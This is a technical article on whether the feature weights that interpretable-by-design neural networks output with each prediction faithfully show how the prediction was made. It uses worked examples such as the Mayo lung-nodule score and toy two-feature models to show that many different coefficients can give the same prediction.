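# Does a per-prediction linear explanation faithfully reflect the model's reasoning? Testing explanations in interpretable-by-design networks

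## What a per-prediction linear explanation claims

A per-prediction linear explanation is a set of weights, one for each input feature, that a machine-learning model outputs together with a prediction. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products gives the score that determines the prediction. Several kinds of neural network work this way, and many of them take tables of data such as medical records, where a doctor may want to know which measurements contributed to a patient's estimated risk. The explanation is part of the calculation, since the network computes its output from these weights. However, the weights do not necessarily show which measurements mattered, or what the score would have been if one of them had been different.

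### The ordinary linear risk score

The simplest relative of these networks is a risk score with fixed weights, such as the Mayo model, which estimates the probability that a lung nodule is malignant. According to the review *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, its developers used records of 419 Mayo Clinic patients to develop the formula and 210 others to validate it. The formula multiplies each of six features by a fixed weight, adds the products and subtracts 6.8272.

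Three of the features describe the patient: age, whether he or she has smoked, and whether he or she has had cancer before. The others describe the nodule: its diameter, whether it lies in an upper lobe, and whether it shows spiculation, a spiky outline. The four yes-or-no features count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number −6.8272 is the intercept, the score of an imaginary patient whose features are all zero. Each multiplier is a coefficient. A coefficient times the patient's own value is a contribution, and the intercept plus the contributions make the score. Here is the arithmetic for a 60-year-old smoker who has never had cancer and has a spiculated 20 mm nodule in a lower lobe:

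| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 60 | 0.0391 | 2.35 |
| Smoking history | 1 | 0.7917 | 0.79 |
| Cancer history | 0 | 1.3388 | 0 |
| Diameter (mm) | 20 | 0.1274 | 2.55 |
| Spiculation | 1 | 1.0407 | 1.04 |
| Upper lobe | 0 | 0.7838 | 0 |

The contributions sum to 6.73, and the score is −0.10. The features rank quite differently by coefficient than by contribution. Cancer history has the largest coefficient but adds nothing for this patient, while age has the smallest coefficient but adds nearly as much as any other feature. This is partly due to the choice of unit. If age were measured in decades, its coefficient would be 0.391, but its contribution would still be 2.35.

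The score of −0.10 is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The formula p = e^score/(1 + e^score) converts it to a probability, here 47%. If the nodule had been in the upper lobe, the score would have been 0.68 and the probability 66%. That would move the patient from the range where needle biopsy is preferable (5% to 65%) to the range where surgery is (above 65%), under the American College of Chest Physicians guidelines as *The Value of a Seven-Autoantibody Panel Combined with the Mayo Model* reports them.

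The contributions therefore add up only on the logit scale, which people find hard to read. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people with risks of 0.10 and 0.25 and a feature whose coefficient is 1.61. One more unit of the feature multiplies both people's odds by five, which raises the lower risk to 0.357 and the higher one to 0.625. Only the second person crosses the 0.5 threshold for "high risk", although both received the same coefficient as their explanation. In the paper's study, 36 skilled participants could not reliably work out what small models of this type would output, even with the coefficients in front of them.

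### Coefficients that depend on the patient

In the Mayo model an extra millimetre of diameter adds 0.1274 for everyone, young or old. To drop that restriction and keep the readable form, one can let the coefficients vary with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from three reasons why a linear model counts as interpretable: its features are things that somebody observed, each coefficient gives a positive or negative amount per feature, and the amounts add without mixing. Then they replaced the fixed coefficients with functions of the input. With an intercept included, the model is

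f(x) = b(x) + Σ θ_i(x)·x_i

where x is the patient's whole list of measurements, x_i is measurement number i, θ_i(x) is its coefficient for this patient and b(x) is the intercept. A deep network, the coefficient generator, reads x and outputs the coefficients. The last step, the linear readout, multiplies and adds. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola noted at once that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

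*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula with a small example. A patient has two measurements, x = (2, 4), and the true outcome is f = x1 + 3·x2 = 14. If the network outputs the coefficients (1, 3) and an intercept of zero, the contributions are 2 and 12. When the network classifies cases instead of predicting a number, Hammer and colleagues interpret the coefficients in the same way, on the logit of each class.

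### Four claims in one display

Someone who sees coefficients 1 and 3, contributions 2 and 12 and a score of 14 may come away believing any of the following:

- (a) The contributions add up to the score.
- (b) The features, and not only the coefficients, carry the prediction.
- (c) The coefficients say how the score would change if a measurement changed.
- (d) The display shows why the network produced these coefficients for this patient.

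Claim (a) holds by construction and needs no experiment, because the network obtained 14 by adding 2 and 12. But the split depends on the choice of reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, point out that every such division compares the patient with some reference point, stated or not. Multiplying a coefficient by the raw measurement makes zero the reference, although no living patient has a blood pressure or body weight of zero. Other developers use the average of the training data as the reference. If the average patient had measurements (1, 5), the same coefficients would give a baseline of 16 and contributions of 1 and −3. These also add up to 14, but the second measurement now lowers the score instead of accounting for most of it.

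Claim (b) holds for the Mayo model because all patients share its coefficients, so any difference between their scores must come from their features. A coefficient generator doesn't guarantee this, because it processes the whole record before it outputs the coefficients 1 and 3. The formula doesn't prevent it from encoding the outcome in those coefficients or in the intercept, so that the measurements hardly matter. The display would look the same either way, but an experimenter can tell the difference by removing or replacing measurements and watching the output.

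To illustrate claim (c), suppose the second measurement rises from 4 to 5. A coefficient of 3 suggests that the score will rise from 14 to 17. But the network computes new coefficients for (2, 5). If these are again (1, 3), the score is 17. If they are (1, 2.5), the score is 14.5, and the predicted increase of 3 is six times the actual increase of 0.5. Claim (c) can also be tested by running the network on the altered input.

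The display does not address claim (d). *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) acknowledges this explicitly for its own model, which adjusts a shared linear rule for each new case using similar training examples. The model's feature contributions add up exactly to the score of a class, but they do not show how a feature affected the choice of similar examples or the fitted coefficients. A feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced both. In a faster variant of the model, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero in 43.8% of the cases from real data. The predictions for these cases could still differ, through the intercept and through the way the model blends ready-made local rules. In the two-measurement example, a third measurement with a coefficient of zero could likewise be why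 the network output (1, 3) and not some other pair.

### Faithful, plausible and true

Claims (b) and (c) are about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the way the model arrives at its output. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what a human expert expects, whether or not the model works that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

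Jacovi and Goldberg also described an imaginary text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights would show them which answers were correct, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier decided. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. A kidney specialist who sees a large contribution from creatinine, a standard blood marker of kidney function, and agrees with it has confirmed only that the explanation is plausible. They added that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so somebody will always find an input on which it fails, and it is more useful to ask how faithful it is for particular models and inputs.

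Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, which may use a measurement for reasons that have little to do with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may have to correct for age by giving it a weight. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows the same effect with two readings. The first is the signal plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone, so subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. The coefficients, 1 and −1, are faithful because the model does subtract the second reading, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from them that the second reading is a sign of the disease.

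Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured a related gap. He trained a linear model to imitate a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model's predictions closely matched the network's, with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Against the actual costs, its R² was only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data.

Claim (c) concerns a number entered into the model. Even if lowering the second measurement by one unit in the input lowers the score by 3, a drug that lowers the same measurement in the patient may not reduce the patient's risk. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions reflect associations, and that reading them as causal effects requires assumptions about the data that authors rarely state.

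### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Coefficients that a network uses to make its prediction are a built-in explanation. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after training, and the model does not use that explanation to make predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known post-hoc method. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that small model are the explanation. For a prediction of flu, for example, sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against.

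Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, based her case against post-hoc explanation on the same limitation. She argued that an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right for 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong.

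A linear explanation may also match the model's output while relying on features the model doesn't use. Rudin cites journalists at ProPublica, who built a linear approximation of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Because their approximation depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin argues that COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She recommends models that supply their own explanations, such as a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes and predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

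Rudin's argument carries over to networks with patient-specific coefficients less than their usual label, "interpretable by design", suggests. A person can read a three-rule list from end to end. In these networks, a person can follow the linear readout, but the coefficients come from a deep network, which Rudin calls a black box. Her argument therefore supports claim (a) but leaves (b) and (c) open. Jacovi and Goldberg made the general point that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs verification, by the same tests that post-hoc methods face. Researchers had already treated attention weights, the numbers by which many language models weight the parts of a text, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

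In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025), Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues call it "inaccurate and often misleading" to describe even linear regression as intrinsically interpretable. They object mainly because a model that a practitioner finds simple may be nearly opaque to a layperson. They do not dispute that the weights are faithful when all features are on a common scale. Ribeiro and colleagues had already remarked that nobody can grasp a linear model in which hundreds of features contribute.

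Correlated features make a linear model's weights hard to interpret, even for readers trained in statistics. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) accepts coefficients as a guide to the size and direction of an effect only when the features are not collinear (strongly correlated with one another). Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, using data that include 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 overlapping features. When two features are nearly identical, raising one weight and lowering the other changes the predictions very little, so the data barely constrain the difference between the weights. The fitted weights then vary from one training sample to the next, and features with nearly the same physical meaning can receive large weights of opposite sign, even in a model that predicts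 new cases well. Penalizing large weights reduces this variation, but Sharma and colleagues found that the pattern of weights can shift with the strength of the penalty while accuracy hardly changes.

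## How a network produces a linear model for each prediction

Statisticians let coefficients vary from case to case long before anyone generated them with a deep network. In 1993 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed the varying-coefficient model, a regression in which each coefficient is a smooth function of another variable. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the formula as

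g(y) = β_0 + Σ x_i·β_i(r_i)

where y is the outcome, g puts it on a suitable scale such as the logit, and r_i is the "effect modifier" that determines the coefficient of x_i. If x_i is blood pressure and r_i is age, for example, a point of blood pressure can count for more at 50 than at 80. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) traces such models back to a 1991 paper by Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu, and notes that they also go by the names "functional coefficient" and "smooth coefficient" models.

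*VCBART* (2020) applies the idea to 27,844 observations of 4,167 participants in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people. It predicts a person's score on a set of cognitive tests from their socioeconomic position at several stages of life and their later health. The effects of these variables may change with age, race, birthplace, marital status and employment.

*Tree-Structured Modelling of Varying Coefficients* (2017) points out that the x-variables keep a linear effect in these models. The modifiers change the size of that effect. As long as the modifiers stay the same, one more unit of x_i moves the score by exactly β_i(r_i), so the coefficients show how the score would change, which is claim (c). But this only works if the two groups of variables are separate, and the formula also allows a variable to modify its own coefficient. For example, if a single feature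 has β(x) = x, then at x = 3 the coefficient is 3 and the contribution is 9. But the score is x², which rises at a rate of 6 per unit at that point, twice the coefficient.

### Self-explaining neural networks

Besides making the coefficients functions of the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replaced the raw measurements with a small number of concepts, h_1(x) to h_k(x), because a single pixel means little to a person, while the irregularity of a piece of tissue means something to a doctor. They also allowed other ways of combining the products than a plain sum. The result is

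f(x) = g(θ_1(x)·h_1(x), …, θ_k(x)·h_k(x))

A model of this form is a self-explaining model if it meets five conditions:

1. g is monotone and additively separable, so the products do not interact with one another.
2. Raising any product θ_i(x)·h_i(x) never lowers the output.
3. The coefficients change little when the concepts change little. Near every input x_0, the change in θ is at most L times the change in h, for some number L.
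4. Each concept is something a person can interpret.
5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum meets the first two conditions, and the last two depend on the application. Only the third restricts the coefficient generator, and it is weak as written, because L can be arbitrarily large and differ from one input to the next. If the concepts are the raw features, any network made of standard layers meets this condition, because its outputs are continuous and have bounded slopes. The admission that an unconstrained model is no more interpretable than any deep network therefore also applies to many models that satisfy the definition. In practice, the restriction comes from a training penalty on the difference between the generated coefficients and the model's actual slopes.

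The training loss has three parts:

L_y + λ·L_θ + ξ·L_h

L_y measures the prediction error, and L_θ is the penalty on the coefficients. L_h belongs to an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the input into the concepts and another reconstructs the input from them. A poor reconstruction raises L_h, so the concepts have to retain the relevant information. To keep the concepts from overlapping, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also encourage sparsity, so that only a few concepts are active for each input. They interpret a concept by looking at the training examples that activate it most. In a model for handwritten digits, one concept appeared to stand for the diagonal strokes common in sevens. That label is a human interpretation of those examples, and another deep network computes the concept itself.

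All the parts train together, and the training data contain outcomes but no correct coefficients. Training can therefore produce any coefficients that predict well and keep the penalties low. The same is true of the other networks described below.

For tables of data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola skipped the learned concepts and set h(x) = x, so that the coefficient generator and the linear readout used the same measurements. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, a model with a very small generator, with layers of 10, 5, 5 and 1 units, was 82.02% accurate, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. In their image experiments, they also made the generator more complex than the concept encoder, because they wanted the model to get most of its flexibility from θ. Most of the computation therefore takes place in the generator, whose workings the explanation does not show.

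### Contextual explanation networks

*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) gives the generator and the readout different data. The generator reads a context c and produces weights, which the readout multiplies by a separate set of attributes x. In the paper's opening example, which classifies households as poor or not poor, the context is a satellite image of the area and the attributes are survey answers. The weights depend on the image, so the same answer can count differently in a city and in the countryside.

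In their general definition, the context determines a probability distribution over coefficients, and the prediction averages over it. Their experiments used the simpler case in which each context gives exactly one set of coefficients, θ = φ(c). Changing a survey answer while keeping the same image then does not affect the coefficients, so the score changes by exactly the amount the answer's coefficient indicates, as in a varying-coefficient model with separate modifiers. This guarantee is less useful when the attributes are computed from the context. If c is a doctor's note and x counts certain words in it, nobody can actually change a count without also changing the note.

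Al-Shedivat and colleagues saw two problems with an unrestricted generator. It might produce unstable, overfitted linear models, and a separate model for each case says little about the data as a whole. They therefore added a dictionary of K linear models, θ_1 to θ_K, which all cases share. Each of these is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. The generator outputs only the proportions in which to mix them:

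θ(c) = Σ α_k(c)·θ_k, with every α_k(c) ≥ 0 and Σ α_k(c) = 1

Suppose the dictionary holds two models, with coefficients (4, 0) and (0, 4). Mixing them in the proportions 1/4 and 3/4 gives (1, 3), the coefficients that produced the score of 14 for the patient with measurements (2, 4). No mixture gives (1, 2.5), because the two coefficients must add to 4. A reader can inspect the whole dictionary in advance to see every model that an explanation may combine.

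Al-Shedivat and colleagues average the coefficients of a set of shared models, so each case gets a single linear model. The older "mixture of experts" also uses a network to weight a set of shared models, but it averages their predictions, so there is no single linear model for each case.

Training adjusts the generator and the dictionary together to maximize the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes. The dictionary limits which coefficients can occur but not how the generator selects among them. If the dictionary has two entries, the generator could use one for every patient it predicts will fall ill and the other for everyone else. Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed an additional entropy-based penalty to discourage this.

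### Interpretable mesomorphic networks

A table of blood tests has no obvious division into context and attributes, so Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use the complete row as both. Their coefficient generator is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another model. "Mesomorphic", a chemistry term for an intermediate phase such as a liquid crystal, here describes a model that is both deep and linear.

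For each class, the hypernetwork outputs a coefficient for every feature and an intercept, so M features and C classes require C × (M + 1) numbers. With 20 measurements and three possible diagnoses, that makes 63 numbers per patient. The readout multiplies the same 20 measurements by each class's coefficients and adds that class's intercept, which gives three scores. A softmax then converts the scores to probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1.

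The training loss is the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the generated weights. This second term, an L1 or lasso penalty, pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero, which shortens the explanation. Kadra and colleagues use no concept encoder, no dictionary and no penalty on the gap between coefficients and slopes. They report that the hypernetwork still learns to generate similar linear models for similar cases, although no term in the loss requires it.

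On 35 classification data sets, Kadra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between their interpretable model and an ordinary network of the same architecture. Their model's median time to make predictions was 0.025 seconds, against 0.020 for the ordinary network.

Because x enters twice, a change in one measurement affects the score in two ways. By the product rule, the slope of the score with respect to x_i is

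θ_i(x) + Σ_j x_j·∂θ_j/∂x_i + ∂b/∂x_i

and the display shows only the first term. The other terms explain why the score rose by only 0.5 instead of 3 when the second measurement went from 4 to 5: its coefficient fell by 0.5, which took away 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A small change in a coefficient can therefore have a large effect when the feature has a large value.

Kadra and colleagues describe a feature's contribution as the effect of setting that feature to zero with the coefficients held fixed, although the hypernetwork would generate new coefficients for the altered row. They also standardize numerical features, so that zero stands for the average, and fill in missing numbers with zero. A missing value entered as a standardized zero contributes exactly zero, whatever its coefficient. It can still affect the prediction, because the hypernetwork takes that zero as input when it generates the other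 features' coefficients.

*HyConEx* (Marszałek, Książek et al., 2025) also uses the coefficients of such a hypernetwork to produce counterfactual examples. For every class the model did not choose, it supplies a slightly altered input that would belong to that class. The counterfactual for class m is x′ = x − W_m, where x is the input and W_m is the row of coefficients for that class. Additional loss terms train the model to assign x′ to class m and to keep x′ close to x and similar to real data.

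The two functions are hard to reconcile. In an ordinary linear model, a class's coefficients point in the direction in which its score rises, so subtracting them from the input lowers that score by the sum of their squares. Marszałek and colleagues instead score x′ with new coefficients that the hypernetwork generates for it, and the class can still score highest under these. The counterfactual therefore describes the whole network, and a reader could not have worked it out from the displayed linear model.

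### RETAIN and patient histories

A medical record is often a sequence of visits instead of a single row. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built a network that generates a coefficient for every entry of every visit. Visit j is a list x_j with one position for each diagnosis, medication or procedure code. The position x_jk is 1 if the visit includes code k and 0 if it does not. The network computes a patient's score in five steps:

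1. A matrix W_emb converts each visit into a list of m numbers, v_j = W_emb·x_j. Column k of the matrix, written W_emb[:,k], represents code k, so v_j is the sum of the columns of the codes recorded at that visit.
2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, reads the visits from the latest to the earliest. A softmax turns its outputs into one weight α_j per visit. These weights are positive and sum to 1.
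3. A second recurrent network reads the same sequence and outputs, for each visit, a list β_j of m numbers between −1 and 1.
4. The network multiplies v_j by β_j entry by entry (written ⊙), then by α_j, and adds up the visits: c = Σ_j α_j·(β_j ⊙ v_j).
5. The score is w^T·c + b, where w is a fixed list of m weights, w^T·c is the sum of the entries of c multiplied by those weights, and b is a fixed intercept.

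The two recurrent networks are the coefficient generator. To find the coefficient of a single code, substitute step 4 into step 5:

score = Σ_j α_j·w^T(β_j ⊙ v_j) + b

Then replace v_j by the sum of its columns, Σ_k x_jk·W_emb[:,k]. Every operation on v_j is linear, so the sum can move to the front:

score = Σ_j Σ_k α_j·w^T(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:,k])·x_jk + b

The contribution of code k at visit j is thus α_j·w^T(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:,k])·x_jk, and everything before x_jk is its coefficient. Suppose m = 2, w = (2, 1), and the column for diabetes is (3, 2). At a recent visit with α = 0.4 and β = (0.5, −0.5), the entry-by-entry product is (1.5, −1). Weighting by w gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the contribution is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the same code also appears at an older visit with α = 0.1 and β = (−0.5, 0.5), it contributes −0.2 there. One diagnosis can raise the score at one visit and lower it at another. The visit weights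 α don't show this because they are always positive. Choi and colleagues caution that α shows which visits were influential but not why.

The derivation needs a linear first step. Choi and colleagues mention that a multilayer network could replace the matrix W_emb, but v_j would then no longer be a sum of separate columns, and the formula would not divide a visit into its codes.

They also hold α and β fixed when they calculate how much each input contributes, comparing these weights to a doctor's attention. But both recurrent networks compute the weights from the patient's codes. If a new visit receives an α of 0.3, the older visits share the remaining 0.7, so their contributions shrink by 30% on average even if their codes and β stay the same.

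A code that is absent from a visit always contributes zero, because x_jk is zero. The display therefore cannot show that the absence of a diagnosis lowered the risk, even though the absence affects v_j and, through it, both sets of weights. In the health records from which Choi and colleagues took their data, the average patient had about 54 visits with three codes each, from a list of 615 code groups. For such a patient, the network generates about 33,500 coefficients, of which only about 165 belong to codes that are present.

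De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted RETAIN to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead in people with diabetes. The inputs are measured amounts instead of ones and zeros, so an input's coefficient no longer equals its contribution to the prediction. They found no benefit in reading the history backwards, the feature that gives RETAIN its name ("reverse time attention").

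### ReLU networks

Some networks compute a linear function of each input without a separate generator. The most common type uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a given patient, some units are on (their input is positive) and the rest are off. The units that are on only multiply and add, so the whole network is a linear model with an intercept as long as no unit switches on or off. *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a linear model exists around every input at which no unit is exactly at the point of switching. Its coefficients are the network's gradient, the exact slopes of the score with respect to each feature.

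Consider a network with two units:

f(x) = 3·max(0, x1 + x2 − 4) + 5·max(0, x1 − 3)

For the patient (2, 4), the first unit is on and the second is off. The score is 6, and the local model is 3·x1 + 3·x2 − 12. A small change in either measurement changes the score by exactly three times as much, so claim (c) holds locally. It stops holding once x1 passes 3, where the second unit switches on and the coefficient of x1 jumps from 3 to 8. The patient (4, 4) has a score of 17, but the local model for (2, 4) gives 12. The theorem guarantees a region around each input but does not specify its size.

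The contributions in this example, 6 and 12, add up to 18, three times the actual score. The missing −12 comes from the network's biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums (here −4 in the first unit). *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out that coefficients alone therefore do not fully describe most ReLU networks. Reporting the intercept as well restores the sum, so claim (a) holds. But this intercept varies with the patient. It falls from −12 to −27 when the second unit switches on, so it carries information about x1 that the display does not attribute to any feature.

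### B-cos networks

Böhle and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the biases out. They also wanted better coefficients, because the local linear models of ReLU networks are exact but usually hard for people to make sense of. They replaced the ordinary unit, which computes w·x, with one that computes

ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger B, its output is close to the maximum only when the input and the weights nearly align, so training favours weights that resemble patterns in the data.

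For a given input, every cosine is just a number, and a layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives a single one:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) · … · W_2(a_2) · W_1(x) · x = W(x)·x

where a_2 to a_L are the inputs of the later layers. The entries of W(x) are the coefficients, and with no intercept the contributions add up exactly to the output. Böhle and colleagues built image classifiers of this kind that exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, extended the method to networks that process graphs such as molecules, with small losses in accuracy. They call the property f(x) = W(x)·x "dynamic linearity". ReLU networks can take a similar form, they note, but their weights do not in general align with the input in the same way.

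These coefficients are not slopes, even though the contributions they give add up exactly to the output. For example, a single unit with B = 2, ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and an output of 4.61. Its coefficients are 0.96·ŵ, or about (0.58, 0.77), so each feature contributes 2.30. Its slopes are about (0.41, 0.98), because a change in x also changes the cosine. Multiplying the slopes by the features gives contributions of 1.66 and 2.95, which also add up to 4.61, but the second feature now contributes nearly twice as much as the first.

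Leaving out the biases also means that an input of all zeros must give a score of zero. If the features are standardized, a patient with average values throughout would get a logit of 0, and so a risk of 50%, however rare the disease. Developers can prevent this by encoding the input differently. In their image experiments, Groß and colleagues supply each region's brightness s together with its complement, 1 − s, so that a black region, where s is 0, still has a nonzero feature for the network to multiply. A medical model could similarly include a feature that is 1 when a diagnosis is absent.

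### The designs compared

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe many of these designs with one formula, a sum of features each multiplied by a generated coefficient, and classify them by the constraint on the coefficients. They warn that without a constraint, a network that computes contributions explicitly may still give unstable or spurious ones.

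| Design | What the generator reads | What the readout multiplies | What constrains the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying-coefficient model | Effect modifiers, usually few | Other features, or the same ones | Each coefficient is a smooth function of its modifier |
| Self-explaining network | The whole input x | Learned concepts h(x), or x itself | Penalty on the gap between coefficients and slopes |
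| Contextual explanation network | Context c | Separate attributes x | Mixture of sparse linear models from a shared dictionary |
| Mesomorphic network | The whole input x | The same x | L1 penalty on the size of the coefficients |
| RETAIN | All visits, after a linear embedding | The codes of each visit | Visit weights sum to 1; variable weights lie between −1 and 1 |
| ReLU network | No separate generator; x determines which units are on | The same x, plus an intercept that depends on x | Coefficients equal the exact slopes until a unit switches |
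| B-cos network | No separate generator; each layer's input rescales its weights | The same x, with no intercept | Weight vectors of length 1; high output only when input and weights align |

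## Why one prediction is compatible with many linear explanations

During training, the prediction error depends only on the score, which is the sum of the contributions and the intercept. Any other coefficients with the same sum would have produced the same error. For the patient with measurements (2, 4) and a score of 14, a network without an intercept only has to satisfy

2·θ_1 + 4·θ_2 = 14

The equation 2·θ_1 + 4·θ_2 = 14 describes a line. The points (1, 3), (7, 0), (0, 3.5), (9, −1) and (−1, 4) all lie on it, so either measurement can have a positive, negative or zero coefficient. Adding an intercept b gives 2·θ_1 + 4·θ_2 + b = 14, which describes a plane. At one point on that plane, both coefficients are zero and the intercept is 14.

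One equation for p coefficients leaves p − 1 free dimensions if at least one feature is not zero, or p if the intercept is free too. A network that generates 20 coefficients and an intercept can therefore vary them in 20 independent directions without changing the patient's score.

An ordinary linear model has the same freedom with one patient but loses it with several. If a second patient has measurements (3, 1) and an outcome of 6, and both patients share their coefficients, only the coefficients (1, 3) fit. A coefficient generator gives each patient separate coefficients, so the second patient adds one equation but also two unknowns. With a thousand patients, a thousand dimensions remain free, even without an intercept.

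The generator is a single network, so it cannot set each patient's coefficients separately, but a simple formula can produce misleading coefficients for every patient. Hammer and colleagues give the example θ_1 = (x1 + 3·x2)/x1 and θ_2 = 0, which yields (7, 0) for the patient above and the correct score for every patient whose x1 is not zero. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) states the general rule that a term β_j(x)·x_j equals β_k(x)·x_k whenever β_k(x) = β_j(x)·x_j/x_k. If the coefficients can depend on all the features, they are not guaranteed to be identifiable, that is, uniquely determined by the predictions.

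Dividing by a feature fails when the feature is zero, but other formulas avoid this. With θ_1 = 1 + x2 and θ_2 = 3 − x1, the extra terms x2·x1 and −x1·x2 cancel for every input. The patient (2, 4) then gets the coefficients (5, 1). A generator with a single linear layer could compute these coefficients.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) makes a parallel argument about attention weights. An attention head, a component of a language model, computes a weighted sum of vectors. If there are more weights than independent directions among the vectors, different weights can give the same output. In a linear readout, the vectors are single numbers (the patient's measurements), so two features are enough to make the coefficients ambiguous.

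### The gap between a coefficient and an effect

In matrix form, the product-rule formula for the slopes of a mesomorphic network is

∇f(x) = θ(x) + J_θ(x)ᵀ·x + ∇b(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the list of true slopes of the score, and J_θ(x) is the matrix with ∂θ_j/∂x_i in row j and column i. The last two terms are the gap between the coefficients and the effects of small changes in the measurements.

For the (7, 0) solution, θ_1 = 1 + 3·x2/x1. Its slope with respect to x1 is −3·x2/x1² = −3, and its slope with respect to x2 is 3/x1 = 1.5. Multiplying both by x1 = 2 gives (−6, 3). The true slopes are therefore (7, 0) + (−6, 3) = (1, 3). The same calculation for the other solutions gives:

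| Generator | θ at (2, 4) | J_θᵀ·x | ∇b | True slopes ∇f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = (1, 3), b = 0 | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| θ = (1 + 3·x2/x1, 0), b = 0 | (7, 0) | (−6, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| θ = (1 + x2, 3 − x1), b = 0 | (5, 1) | (−4, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| θ = (0, 0), b = x1 + 3·x2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

The last column never changes because all four networks compute the same function. They are therefore equally accurate by any measure, but only the first shows the effects of the measurements.

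Coefficients can misstate a feature's effect even for small changes in the input. *LocalGLMnet* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2021) proposes a network that generates coefficients for each case and has one fixed intercept for all cases. The paper interprets the network's output as a local linear model because the coefficients are approximately constant in a small enough neighbourhood. But this is also true of the (7, 0) solution. If x2 rises by 0.01, θ_1 rises from 7 to 7.015, or about 0.2%. Multiplied by x1 = 2, this increase raises the score by 0.03, which is the full effect of x2, although the coefficient of x2 is zero. For the coefficients to show the features' local effects, they must change so slowly that the change stays small even after multiplication by the features.

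The gap disappears if the coefficients and intercept are the same for everyone, or if the generator does not read the features. The second case occurs in the contextual explanation network that takes a satellite image as context and survey answers as features. Holding the context fixed then means comparing households in the same area that gave different answers. The data include such households, and each one adds an equation for the same coefficients, so the data can determine the coefficients much as they do in an ordinary linear model.

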